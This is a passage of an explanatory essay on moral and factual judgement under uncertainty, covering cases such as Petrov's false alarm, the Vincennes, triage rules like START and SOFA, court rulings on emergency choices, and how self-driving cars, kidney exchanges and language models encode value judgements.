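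One reason surrogates misjudge what patients want is that they consult their own wishes. Angela Fagerlin and her colleagues found in 2001 that surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the patient's. Surrogates also lack the feedback that skilled intuition requires, because the patient usually cannot tell them whether they chose correctly.

The 68% is less impressive than it may sound. If 70% of patients would refuse a certain treatment, someone who had never met them could be right 70% of the time by always predicting refusal, which is part of the case for machines that predict patients' wishes. But surrogates aren't to blame for all of the remaining 32%. Patients sometimes change their answers, so even a relative who knew a patient's usual view perfectly would sometimes be wrong. Many patients also want their family to decide even if the family predicts their wishes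 wrongly, and a test of accuracy doesn't measure that preference.

### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Its pilots did not answer the ship's radio warnings, and the captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

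The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's equipment had recorded the plane climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them. The plane was transmitting a civilian code, but one crew member had reported a military one. The inquiry suggested that after this report, others under stress had unconsciously made later information fit the idea of an attack. It called this "scenario fulfillment".

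Klein's model can explain both the Vincennes crew's mistake and the fire officer's evacuation of the burning house. In each case people mistook the situation for a familiar one. The fire officer noticed that the evidence did not fit and withdrew, while the crew misread the evidence that should have made them doubt. According to Kahneman and Klein, the disaster led the Navy to start a research programme on decisions under stress, and the study of decisions in natural settings became a movement soon afterwards.

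The difficulty was mainly factual, since nobody on the ship thought it right to shoot down an airliner. But a captain who cannot be certain also has to decide how sure he must be before firing, which is a moral question. The year before, two Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the USS Stark, which had not fired in its own defence. Suppose a successful attack would kill 40 sailors, firing would prevent it, and the plane, if not hostile, carries 290 people. If p is the chance that the plane is attacking, firing leads to fewer innocent deaths on average only if 40 × p is greater than 290 × (1 − p), or p is above about 88%. The threshold would be lower for a captain who gave extra weight to his own crew, and higher for one who thought killing civilians was worse than failing to protect sailors.

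### Why most alarms can be false

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had registered as missile launches.

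Petrov's conclusion makes more sense given the base rate, which is how often there is actually something to detect. Suppose one warning period in 1,000 contains an attack, and the detector is right 95% of the time whether or not there is one. In 100,000 periods there will be 100 attacks, and the detector will raise the alarm in 95 of them. It will also raise a false alarm in 5% of the other 99,900 periods, which is 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, will be real. Someone who knows only that the detector is 95% accurate might easily put the chance of an attack at 95%.

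If an independent, equally accurate radar also reports missiles, the chance of an attack rises from about 2% to about 27%. If the radar should be able to detect missiles but finds none, the chance falls back to one in 1,000. Repeated warnings from the same satellites are much weaker evidence, because the sunlight that caused one alarm can cause another.

Petrov gave reasons of this kind in later interviews. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, he did not trust the new satellite system, and he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. But he later described the odds as about fifty-fifty, far above 2%. Relations between the superpowers were unusually bad that month, so there was good reason to think an attack more likely than usual, though nobody could have reliably estimated how likely.

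He had to judge a factual question, whether the missiles existed. Whether to launch Soviet missiles in return, and so kill millions of people, would have been a moral decision for the country's leaders. The factual and moral questions are still hard to separate completely, because a 2% chance of a nuclear attack is too large to ignore, and knowing the probability is not enough to decide what to do about it.

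The same arithmetic applies to ambulance crews. Only about 3% of the injured patients in the English study met its standard for serious injury. At the measured sensitivity and specificity, crews would correctly identify about 14 of the 31 seriously injured patients in every 1,000 and call ahead for about 53 of the others. Roughly four out of five calls would therefore be false alarms, even though the crews correctly judged 94.5% of the patients without serious injuries.

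### Thirty-five seconds over New York

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived.

His radio exchanges with air traffic control fit Klein's model well, because he took up the options one at a time and dropped each airport when he judged that the plane could not reach it. He first said that he was turning back to LaGuardia. When the controller offered him a runway there, he replied that he was unable to reach it and might end up in the Hudson. He then asked about Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, rejected that too, and said that he would be in the river. He had never landed an airliner on water, but his choice depended mostly on judging height, speed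 and distance, which he had practiced for decades.

The NTSB later tested whether the plane could have reached a runway. In its simulator trials, pilots who knew what was going to happen and turned immediately succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts (7 of 13 at LaGuardia and 1 of 2 at Teterboro). The investigators then ran a trial with a 35-second delay before the turn, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the situation and decide what to do. That attempt ended in a crash. It was only one trial, but the result is not surprising, because a plane without engine power loses height every second.

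The successful attempts therefore show what a pilot who already knew what to do could achieve. Even if Sullenberger had turned at once, an 8-in-15 chance of reaching a runway would have saved about 83 of the 155 people on average, assuming a failed attempt killed everyone on board. Landing on the river was the better choice if it could be expected to save more than that. The NTSB concluded that the river had offered the best chance of survival.

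This difficulty, too, was almost entirely factual. Sullenberger did not have to weigh the passengers against the people below, because a failed return could also have killed people on the ground in one of the most crowded places in the country. The risk to them was another reason to choose the river.

### The trouble with famous successes

Petrov and Sullenberger probably decided well, but their stories are weak evidence of how reliable such people are. An officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would have done what Petrov did that night, so one false alarm can't show whether someone has good judgement or a habit of ignoring alarms. With the detector described above, an officer with that habit would be correct on 98% of alarms but would miss every real attack.

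The people on Flight 1549 were also lucky. It was daylight, the river was calm, and ferries reached the passengers within minutes. The plane carried rafts meant for flights over open water, though the rules did not require them on that route. An equally good decision on a stormy night might have ended in many deaths, and few people would now cite it as an example of expert judgement.

The evacuation of the burning house raises the same problem. Klein heard about it because the floor collapsed. Officers must sometimes feel the same unease and order their crews out of a building that stays up, but those occasions are easy to forget, and in some of them somebody inside may have died because the crew left. To know how reliable this unease is, researchers would need to count every evacuation it prompted and every collapse that nobody foresaw. Famous failures are an equally poor guide, because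 ships whose crews correctly identified an airliner did not become known around the world as the Vincennes did.

The English ambulance study avoided much of this problem. Fuller and colleagues took a random sample of the injured patients whom crews brought to hospital, and used a national register to find the seriously injured ones, whether or not the crews had recognised them. Researchers cannot easily use that method for aviation or missile warning, because double engine failures are rare and no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. Simulators can supply more cases, but people who know that an emergency is coming can start solving it before a real crew would have recognised it, as the pilots in the NTSB's trials showed.

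## Rules made before the emergency

The pilots who reached a runway in the NTSB's simulator had an advantage because they knew what was coming. A rule made beforehand can give people in a real emergency some of that advantage. The people who write it have months to decide whose needs come first, while nobody is in danger. They can publish a draft and change it after hearing objections. The person at the scene then only has to work out which category a casualty or situation belongs to.

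That remaining task is mostly factual, so researchers can check how well people do it. They cannot check the moral choice in the same way, but anyone can read the rule and argue about it before someone dies because of it. The people who write the rule usually don't know whom it will help. They are in roughly the same position as the people who share Taurek's rescue ship and agree on a policy before anyone needs rescuing.

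### Sorting casualties by colour

START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) is a rule for accidents with more casualties than rescuers can treat. A hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, developed it in the 1980s. A responder spends less than a minute on each casualty and attaches a coloured tag. Green means minor injuries, yellow means the person can wait, red means the person needs immediate treatment, and black means dead or beyond help.

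Suppose a train has derailed. The responder first calls out that everyone who can walk should go to a meeting point, and those who do are green. One woman stays on the ground, so he checks whether she is breathing. If she were not, he would open her airway, then tag her red if she started to breathe and black if she did not. She is breathing, so he counts her breaths. More than 30 a minute would make her red, but she takes 24. He then finds a pulse at her wrist; without one, she would also be red. Finally, he asks her to squeeze his hand. She does, which shows she can follow a simple instruction, so he gives her a yellow tag.

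The hardest moral choice in START is the black tag. On an ordinary call, an ambulance crew would often try to resuscitate someone who had just stopped breathing. Under START, the responder opens the airway and, if the person still doesn't breathe, tags them black and moves on, because other people could die while he treated someone who would probably die anyway. This is the consequentialist choice, and because the rule was made in advance, he does not have to work it out at the scene.

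People apply START fairly accurately in exercises. In *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time*, responders correctly sorted 83.6% of 1,090 simulated casualties. They gave 12.6% too high a priority and 3.7% too low a priority. But an exercise mainly tests whether responders follow the rule, and a responder who follows it perfectly can still give a patient the wrong priority. For example, the woman beside the train might be bleeding internally, but her pulse might not weaken for another half hour.

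Results with real patients are much worse. The review *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* describes an American study of 100 injured patients in which START gave too low a priority to 33 and too high a priority to 12. The published percentages imply that it gave a red tag to only 4 of the 29 patients who needed one. Another review, *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*, covers Kahn and colleagues' study of a train crash. No tag colour reached both 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and many people got too high a priority. START identified everyone who needed a red tag, but the confidence interval ran from 16% to 100%, which suggests there were only two such patients. START was better at ranking victims by urgency. A victim with a worse outcome had an 81% chance of being in a more urgent category than a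 victim with a better outcome.

A different rule might miss fewer people but raise more false alarms. In *The implication of a translational triage tool in mass casualty incidents*, 164 participants sorted patients described on cards. START had a sensitivity of 91.7% and a specificity of 77.2%, while a newer tool had 99.2% and 65.7%. Anyone choosing between them has to decide how many extra false alarms to accept for each additional patient caught. English ambulance crews face the same trade-off when they rely partly on their own judgement, but whoever writes a rule decides it once for everybody.

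Rules made in advance also have to cover the cases that will come up. A healthy baby can breathe more than 30 times a minute, so START would give many uninjured babies a red tag. In 1995 the American doctor Lou Romig wrote a separate version for children.

### Ranking patients for a ventilator

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals had to plan for having more patients than ventilators. According to *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, every American plan for such shortages abandoned first come, first served and gave priority to the patients most likely to survive. Most plans estimated patients' chances of survival with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* cites a survey in which 20 of 26 ventilator policies relied on it. A European working group had developed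 the score in 1994 to describe how ill patients with sepsis were, not to predict survival.

SOFA gives 0 to 4 points, with higher scores being worse, for each of six systems: the lungs, blood clotting, the liver, the circulation, the brain and the kidneys. A man with COVID-19 might get 3 points for his lungs and 1 each for low blood pressure, slightly weak kidneys and a low platelet count, for a total of 6. Guidelines that New York State published in 2015 would put him in the group with the highest priority. A score from 8 to 11 would put him in the middle group, and with a score above 11 he would get no ventilator. If two patients in the same group need the last machine, a lottery decides who gets it. Doctors score each patient again after 48 and 120 hours, and can take the ventilator away from one who is not improving.

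How well such a rule works depends on how well the score predicts death. Researchers usually measure this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient who died had a worse score than a random patient who survived. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect predictor would get 1. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.883 for 320 COVID-19 patients at Henry Ford Hospital. Everyone with a score below 2 survived, and everyone above 11 died. But in *Serial SOFA‐score trends in ICU‐admitted COVID‐19 patients as predictor of 28‐day mortality*, patients' first scores had an AUC of only 0.57.

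The lower figure is probably the better guide to rationing. All the patients in that study needed help with breathing, as all the candidates for a ventilator would, while only 111 of the 320 at Henry Ford had a breathing tube. Deaths are easier to predict when some patients are much less ill than others. An AUC of 0.57 means that, given two patients of whom only one would survive, the score would favour the survivor about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 for Taurek's coin. The patients' average score over their whole stay predicted survival better, with an AUC of 0.77, but doctors can't know that average on the day a patient needs the ventilator.

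The score may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that, among 2,320 patients in Yale's hospitals, Black patients had greater odds than white patients of scoring 6 or more. This difference would not be an error if Black patients were also more likely to die. But if the same score corresponds to different risks of death in different groups, ranking by score can put patients in the wrong order. Suppose that a score of 8 corresponds to a 40% risk of death for white patients and a 30% risk for Black patients, and that a white patient with a score of 7 has a 35% risk. A rule that ranks by score would put the white patient with 7 ahead of the Black patient with 8, even though the Black patient is more likely to live.

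There is good evidence of errors in this direction. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a pre-pandemic study of 166,751 intensive care patients in which SOFA overestimated deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. In *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, Black patients with COVID-19 had higher scores than other patients but no significant difference in in-hospital deaths. The data came from one health system and cannot rule out a small difference.

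During a surge, staff in one region scored 498 intensive care patients under a rationing system in case they had to ration care. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* found that nearly twice the proportion of Black patients as of other patients fell into the lowest priority group. The system was also designed to save the most years of life, so SOFA may not explain the whole gap.

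The evidence that the score is biased against disabled people comes more from how it works than from patients' outcomes. Suppose the man with 6 points has cerebral palsy and has never been able to speak. SOFA assesses the brain with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which would give him 1 point out of 5 for speech and lower his total on that scale from 15 to 11. This adds 2 points to his SOFA score, and the new total of 8 moves him down into the middle group, though his speech has no bearing on whether he will survive. We can't tell from this arithmetic how often this happened. In 2020, after complaints from disability groups, the civil rights office of the US health department got several states to revise their plans.

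### How courts judge a choice made under pressure

Courts also apply rules that existed before the emergency, but they do so afterwards, often to people who had no time to think about the law. In July 1884 the English yacht Mignonette sank in the South Atlantic, and its crew of four escaped in an open boat with almost no food. After nearly three weeks the captain, Tom Dudley, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was 17 and already very ill. Another of the crew, Edwin Stephens, had agreed to it. The three survivors lived on the boy's body until a ship found them four days later. A jury found that they would probably have died otherwise, and that Parker would probably have died first.

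The judges still convicted Dudley and Stephens of murder. Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, asked who was to judge such a necessity and how anyone could compare the value of lives. He pointed out that the men had picked the weakest. He also admitted that judges must often set standards they could not meet themselves. The court sentenced both men to death, and the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

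The law therefore did not permit such killings in advance, but this one was treated leniently afterwards. Consequentialists may find this inconsistent, since the killing probably saved three lives and shortened a dying boy's life by a few days at most. But a legal permission would apply to every boat, and the people deciding whether a killing was necessary would be those who stood to gain from it. Coleridge's worry was partly about legitimacy, so a more accurate estimate of Parker's chances would not have removed it.

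American law on police use of force gives officers more discretion. *Graham v. Connor* (1989) concerned Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw the queue and hurried out again. The police thought this suspicious, stopped him and injured him. The US Supreme Court held that courts should ask whether the force was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight, and should allow for the split-second judgements officers often have to make. This test is close to judging a decision by the evidence available at the time. It is a standard rather than a rule like START, because it tells an officer very little about what to do and leaves most of the moral questions for a judge to decide.

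Some courts considered only the last few seconds when deciding whether a police shooting was reasonable. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car and, two seconds later, fired into it without being able to see inside, killing Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and ruled for Felix, because an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life. Judge Higginbotham, who wrote the appeal court's opinion, added that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could have considered what came before.

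In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the two-second limit. Earlier events may show why a reasonable officer would have seen a driver's behaviour as threatening or as harmless. The justices did not decide whether Felix's choice to jump onto the car should count against him, and they sent the case back.

The same question arises about the dispatchers in San Bernardino, whose worse mistake came before they had to choose a track.

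Justice Kavanaugh, joined by three colleagues, agreed with the ruling but stressed how bad an officer's options are when a driver pulls away. The officer can let the car go, chase it, shoot at its tyres or try to hold on to it, and any of these may get somebody killed. Kavanaugh cited a report that more than 500 bystanders died in police chases between 2017 and 2022. These dangers are a good reason not to expect perfect choices from officers, and to make some of the choices for them in advance. New York City's police department, for example, has barred officers since 1972 from firing at a moving car unless someone in it threatens them with something other than the car.

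### The airliner nobody may shoot down

A German law of January 2005, written after the attacks of September 11, 2001, allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner heading for a crowded target. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the law, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in February 2006.

The court struck down the law partly because the federation had no power to pass it. The court also held that the law violated the passengers' right to life and human dignity. Its press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), explains that a state that kills innocent passengers to save people on the ground treats those passengers as "mere objects". The court rejected the argument that the passengers would die soon anyway, because a life has the same protection however little of it is left.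 It called the idea that people who board a plane consent to being shot down an unrealistic fiction. It also doubted that a minister would always have a complete picture of the facts in time. The Vincennes case is an example of a trained crew badly misjudging an aircraft.

The court described the killing as a means of saving others, but philosophers usually use "means" in a different sense. Shooting down the plane would save the people on the ground even if the passengers vanished just before the missile hit. By the test that Thomson tried on the bystander, the passengers' deaths are therefore a side effect, and the case looks more like Switch than Footbridge. The court's argument is better understood as being about who may make the choice. The passengers are helpless and have done nothing wrong, and the state, which owes them protection, would be disposing of their lives without asking them.

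The court took a different view of a plane carrying only attackers. It reasoned that they had created the danger and could end it by giving up, so shooting them down would respect their dignity as people responsible for their acts. It struck down that part of the law only because the federal legislature lacked the power to pass it.

The court made the deontological choice in advance, regardless of how many lives could be saved. No law would authorise a minister to shoot down a plane carrying 100 people, even to save 10,000 in a stadium. The court did not decide whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime, which leaves room for the kind of leniency that Dudley and Stephens received. Germany's rules for automated vehicles reflect a similar reluctance to trade lives.

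### Germany's triage law

The same court has also ordered parliament to make a rule. Early in the pandemic, German doctors had only the recommendations of medical associations for choosing among intensive care patients. Nine people, most of them with severe disabilities, complained that the recommendations did not protect them. In December 2021 the court agreed. According to its press release *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021), parliament had violated the constitution by doing nothing to prevent discrimination in triage. The court left parliament some freedom in how to prevent it.

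Unlike the people who share Taurek's rescue ship, the complainants already knew that a rule that took long-term health or frailty into account would work against them.

Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act, which the Library of Congress describes in *Germany* (2025). Doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. Doctors could not take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, although the New York guidelines allow this.

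This last ban can lead to more deaths. If the patient on the last ventilator has a 10% chance of survival and a new arrival has a 70% chance, leaving the ventilator with the first patient saves 0.6 fewer people on average than moving it to the second. But the ban also means that nobody in intensive care has to fear losing their ventilator to a patient who is more likely to survive.

Fourteen doctors, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged the law as an interference with their profession, and the court declared it void in a decision published in November 2025. It held that the law restricted the doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federation had no power to pass it, because such matters belong to the states. The court did not say that the criteria were wrong, which shows that a rule can fail for lack of legitimacy while its correctness remains an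 open question. Two of the eight judges dissented. Ärztekammer Bremen, a regional medical association, welcomed the result in a press release, *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* ("Doctors' freedom to choose a treatment matters greatly", 2025).

Section 5c also had gaps, because it applied only when an infectious disease had at least partly caused the shortage. It would have given no guidance after an earthquake or in a war.

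The 2021 order still stands, so somebody has to write a new rule, and drafting it has revived the old disagreements. In April 2026 the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, published a position paper on how to carry out the court's decisions. The alliance wants to keep the ban on removing patients from treatment. It also wants to stop doctors from comparing survival chances among patients who each have a real prospect of surviving intensive care, but the paper does not explain how doctors should then choose.

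If doctors drew lots between a patient with an 80% chance of survival and one with a 40% chance, they would save 0.6 people on average, compared with 0.8 if they always chose the first, a difference of 20 lives in 100 such choices. But this assumes the estimates are right. If the second patient also has an 80% chance, and the doctor puts it at 40% because of a disability that doesn't affect survival, then ranking saves no more lives than drawing lots, and the disabled patient never gets the bed. How many lives the proposal would lose therefore depends largely on how accurately doctors judge the prospects of disabled patients, and the SOFA score's record on such estimates is not encouraging.

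In June 2026 the health ministers of the German states agreed without a dissenting vote that a law was necessary. The minutes of their meeting, the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), show that they could not yet settle whether the states could pass it or the federation had to, so they commissioned a legal opinion. Until a law is passed, German doctors are again relying on the professional recommendations that the court found inadequate in 2021.

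## How machines are made to choose

A responder who uses START can depart from the rule when it gives an absurd result, such as a red tag for a healthy baby. A machine applies its rule even then, so its designers have to decide more in advance. They can express each value judgement as a number or a constraint, as in kidney exchanges and planning software for self-driving cars. Or they can train the machine on what people choose or write, so that the numbers come from the training.

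### Adding up risk on the road

Suppose a self-driving car has to pass a cyclist on a narrow road. Path A runs close to the cyclist. Path B leaves more room but takes the car near a concrete barrier, where a crash could hurt the passenger. The car's planner can give each path a cost by multiplying three numbers for each person at risk and adding up the results:

cost of a path = sum of (weight × probability of a collision × harm)

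Harm runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). If both people have a weight of 1, the costs are as follows.

| | Cyclist | Passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.0160 | 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003 | 0.0163 |
| Path B | 0.004 × 0.8 = 0.0032 | 0.03 × 0.3 = 0.0090 | 0.0122 |

The planner takes path B because it has the lower score. If the designers double the weight given to the passenger, A scores 0.0166 and B scores 0.0212, so the car takes A and passes close to the cyclist. The planner switches to A once the passenger's weight rises above about 1.47.

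*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a working planner of this kind. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each poses to everybody nearby, and selects one. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the planner uses those predictions to calculate the probability of a collision. To estimate harm, it first calculates how much a collision would change each party's speed. If a 1,500 kg car runs into a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is going 10 metres per second slower, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. A formula fitted to American crash records then converts that change, together with the point of impact, into a probability of serious injury.

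The harm score ignores age and gender. Geisslinger and colleagues also declined to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong injury. But their score is the probability of an injury that is serious or worse, so it treats a badly broken leg and a death alike, which is a value judgement too.

Their planner attaches weights to principles instead of people. One principle is to minimise the average risk, which favours B in the example. Another is to keep risks equal, which also favours B, because the two people's risks differ by 0.0058 on B and by 0.0157 on A. A third is to limit only the worst possible harm, however unlikely, which favours neither path, since the cyclist could suffer a harm of 0.8 on either. The fourth is to give less weight to the risks of people responsible for the danger. If the planner halved the cyclist's risk because the cyclist had broken a traffic rule, the totals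 would be 0.0083 for A and 0.0106 for B, so the average would favour A.

The planner also has a ceiling on acceptable risk, which it may exceed only if no other path is available. A ceiling of 0.01 would rule out path A whatever the weights, because the cyclist's risk on it is 0.016. Geisslinger and colleagues do not set the ceiling or the weights, and they think all road users should agree on them.

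They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, weighting its principles equally, and compared it with a planner that minimised only its own car's risk. In the most dangerous moments, their planner exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk, and the car's occupants to slightly more. The two planners differed less in the harm caused by accidents that occurred in the simulation, perhaps because there were few of them. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the tests left out the principle about responsibility.

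A planner like this does not panic or mishandle the controls as a hurried driver might, but it can inherit errors from the data behind its estimates. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) raises the concern that self-driving cars may be worse at detecting pedestrians than at detecting other road users. Suppose the weights are equal, but the software underestimates the chance of hitting the cyclist by half on both paths. The totals are again 0.0083 and 0.0106, and the car takes path A, as if its designers had decided that cyclists matter half as much. Checking only the weights would not reveal this error.

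### Whether cars face trolley problems

Some philosophers think trolley cases are a poor guide to programming a car. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the two differ in three ways. Many people decide together how a car should behave, long before any accident. They have to consider legal and moral responsibility, which trolley cases set aside. They also have to weigh risks, whereas Thomson's bystander knows exactly who will die. Johannes Himmelreich added in 2018 that real trolley cases would be very rare, because a car would have to be unable to avoid a collision and still have enough control to choose whom to hit. He thought everyday situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing, deserved more attention.

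Geoff Keeling replied in 2020 that trolley cases do not have to resemble driving to be useful. They test whether one feature of a choice matters morally by holding everything else fixed, much as a laboratory experiment isolates one cause. A feature that matters when deaths are certain may also matter when they are only possible.

The cyclist example partly supports both sides. Nobody in it is certain to be hurt, and the designers have plenty of time to decide, as Nyholm and Smids say. But if cars met this situation 10,000 times, path A would lead to about 200 collisions with cyclists and 10 crashes that hurt passengers, while path B would lead to about 40 collisions with cyclists and 300 crashes that hurt passengers. The designers would therefore know roughly how many cyclists and passengers to expect among the victims, though not who they would be.

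Trolley cases can also show what a formula leaves out. If every death is certain and everyone is weighted equally, adding up the harm favours both diverting the boxcar in Switch and pushing the man in Footbridge, because one death is less harm than five. The formula has no term for using somebody's body as a means. The principles of equal risk and worst harm do not help, because they rate one death and five deaths the same. A designer who thinks the difference between the two cases matters would have to add another term or a constraint.

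Geisslinger and colleagues follow a European Commission expert group in treating dilemmas as the extreme case of managing risk. That seems a sensible way to design a car, but replacing certainties with probabilities does not settle the moral question.

### From priorities to kidneys

Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who would give them one but is not a match. In a kidney exchange, these pairs swap donors. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but one pair will be left out. Pairs can also form longer loops, in which each patient receives a kidney from the previous pair's donor. Exchanges keep loops short, usually two to four pairs, because the operations have to happen simultaneously so that no donor can back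 out once his own patient has a kidney.

An algorithm gives each possible transplant a weight, then searches for the set of loops that has the highest total weight without using any pair twice. If every transplant has the same weight, this set treats the most patients. A large pool has far too many combinations for a person to compare.

A committee often sets the weights. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes this process as ad hoc and hard for outsiders to follow. The American exchange, for example, considered whether a patient had previously donated an organ and which hospital had registered the pair. Freedman and colleagues wanted to see whether the weights could come from the public's priorities instead.

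The researchers first asked 100 people online which facts about a patient should count. Eighty mentioned age, 53 mentioned behaviour that affects health, and 44 mentioned general health. Far fewer thought that these should not count. The question had given age as an example, which probably made more people mention it. The researchers then described eight imaginary patients, who were either 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 participants chose between every pair of patients. These participants picked the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94.0% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission in 6.4%.

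To turn these choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each patient a score p. The chance that a person will choose patient i over patient j is then:

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank had a score of 1, the otherwise identical heavy drinker had 0.103, and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank had 0.070. The model therefore predicts that people would choose the 30-year-old heavy drinker over the 70-year-old about 60% of the time, since 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070) is about 0.60.

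Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients the exchange can treat, then chooses the solution with the highest total score among those that treat that many. It would never treat one favoured patient instead of two others. They had not asked people about such choices and thought it would be wrong to guess the answers.

In simulations of five years of matching, the old and new algorithms both found kidneys for about 62% of patients. The old one matched all eight kinds of patient about equally often, while the new one matched the most popular kind nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of the change was among patient-donor pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order made very little difference,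 so the ranking mattered much more than the exact scores.

People's values enter this design in several places. Whoever puts the number of transplants first sides with Parfit against Taurek. The researchers chose which facts to include and whom to ask, and the respondents ranked the patients. Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange, where patients, donors and surgeons should also have a say.

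Averaging many answers removes some errors, such as random slips, but not prejudices that most people share. It can also turn a weak preference into a strict rule. If the younger heavy drinker and the older light drinker are competing for the last place in an otherwise equal match, the algorithm always chooses the younger one, although about 40% of people would choose the other. A small change in opinion could reverse the ranking and every such decision. This is a real possibility, because Boerstler and colleagues found that people often changed their minds about patients whose claims were close.

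### Forty million choices

The Moral Machine website collected choices on a much larger scale. Visitors saw a self-driving car that could not stop and decided which of two groups it should kill. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million of these decisions, from 233 countries and territories. The scenes varied nine factors: whether the characters were humans or pets, their age, sex, fitness, social status and number, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

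Because the website varied the scenes at random, the researchers could estimate how much each factor changed people's choices on average. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and young people over old.

The strength of these preferences varied by region. Awad and colleagues sorted countries into Western, Eastern and Southern groups. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group, which included many Asian countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern group, which included much of Latin America. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. A designer who wants a car to follow public opinion therefore has to decide whose opinion it should follow, and whether it should behave differently in different countries.

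Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) worked out how a machine could use such data. They modelled the choices of each of about 1.3 million visitors, then combined the models to predict which option the visitors would collectively prefer in a new case. A triage programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, draws on trusted experts rather than the public.

Critics object that the website did not let people say that a fact about the victims should make no difference. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in 2020 that most people chose to treat everyone equally when they had that option. The 40 million answers may therefore record how people choose when they have to discriminate, rather than whether they want cars to discriminate. A German government ethics commission had said in 2017 that cars must not choose between victims by age, sex or other personal features. As with the website's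 trolley cases, the visitors who answered were not a representative sample.

These objections are strongest against training a car to copy the answers. It would learn to favour people of high social status over people of low status, as the visitors did on average, and more data would only make it copy this preference more exactly. The answers are still useful evidence of which policies people would resist.

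### Language models in the same dilemmas

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn from people, but less directly. They first learn to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing. Companies then fine-tune them, training them further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers. The human value judgements come from the people who wrote the text, the people who rate the answers, and the companies that write the guidelines for the examples and ratings. Nobody sets an explicit weight for, say, a cyclist's life, so researchers have to infer a model's priorities from its choices.

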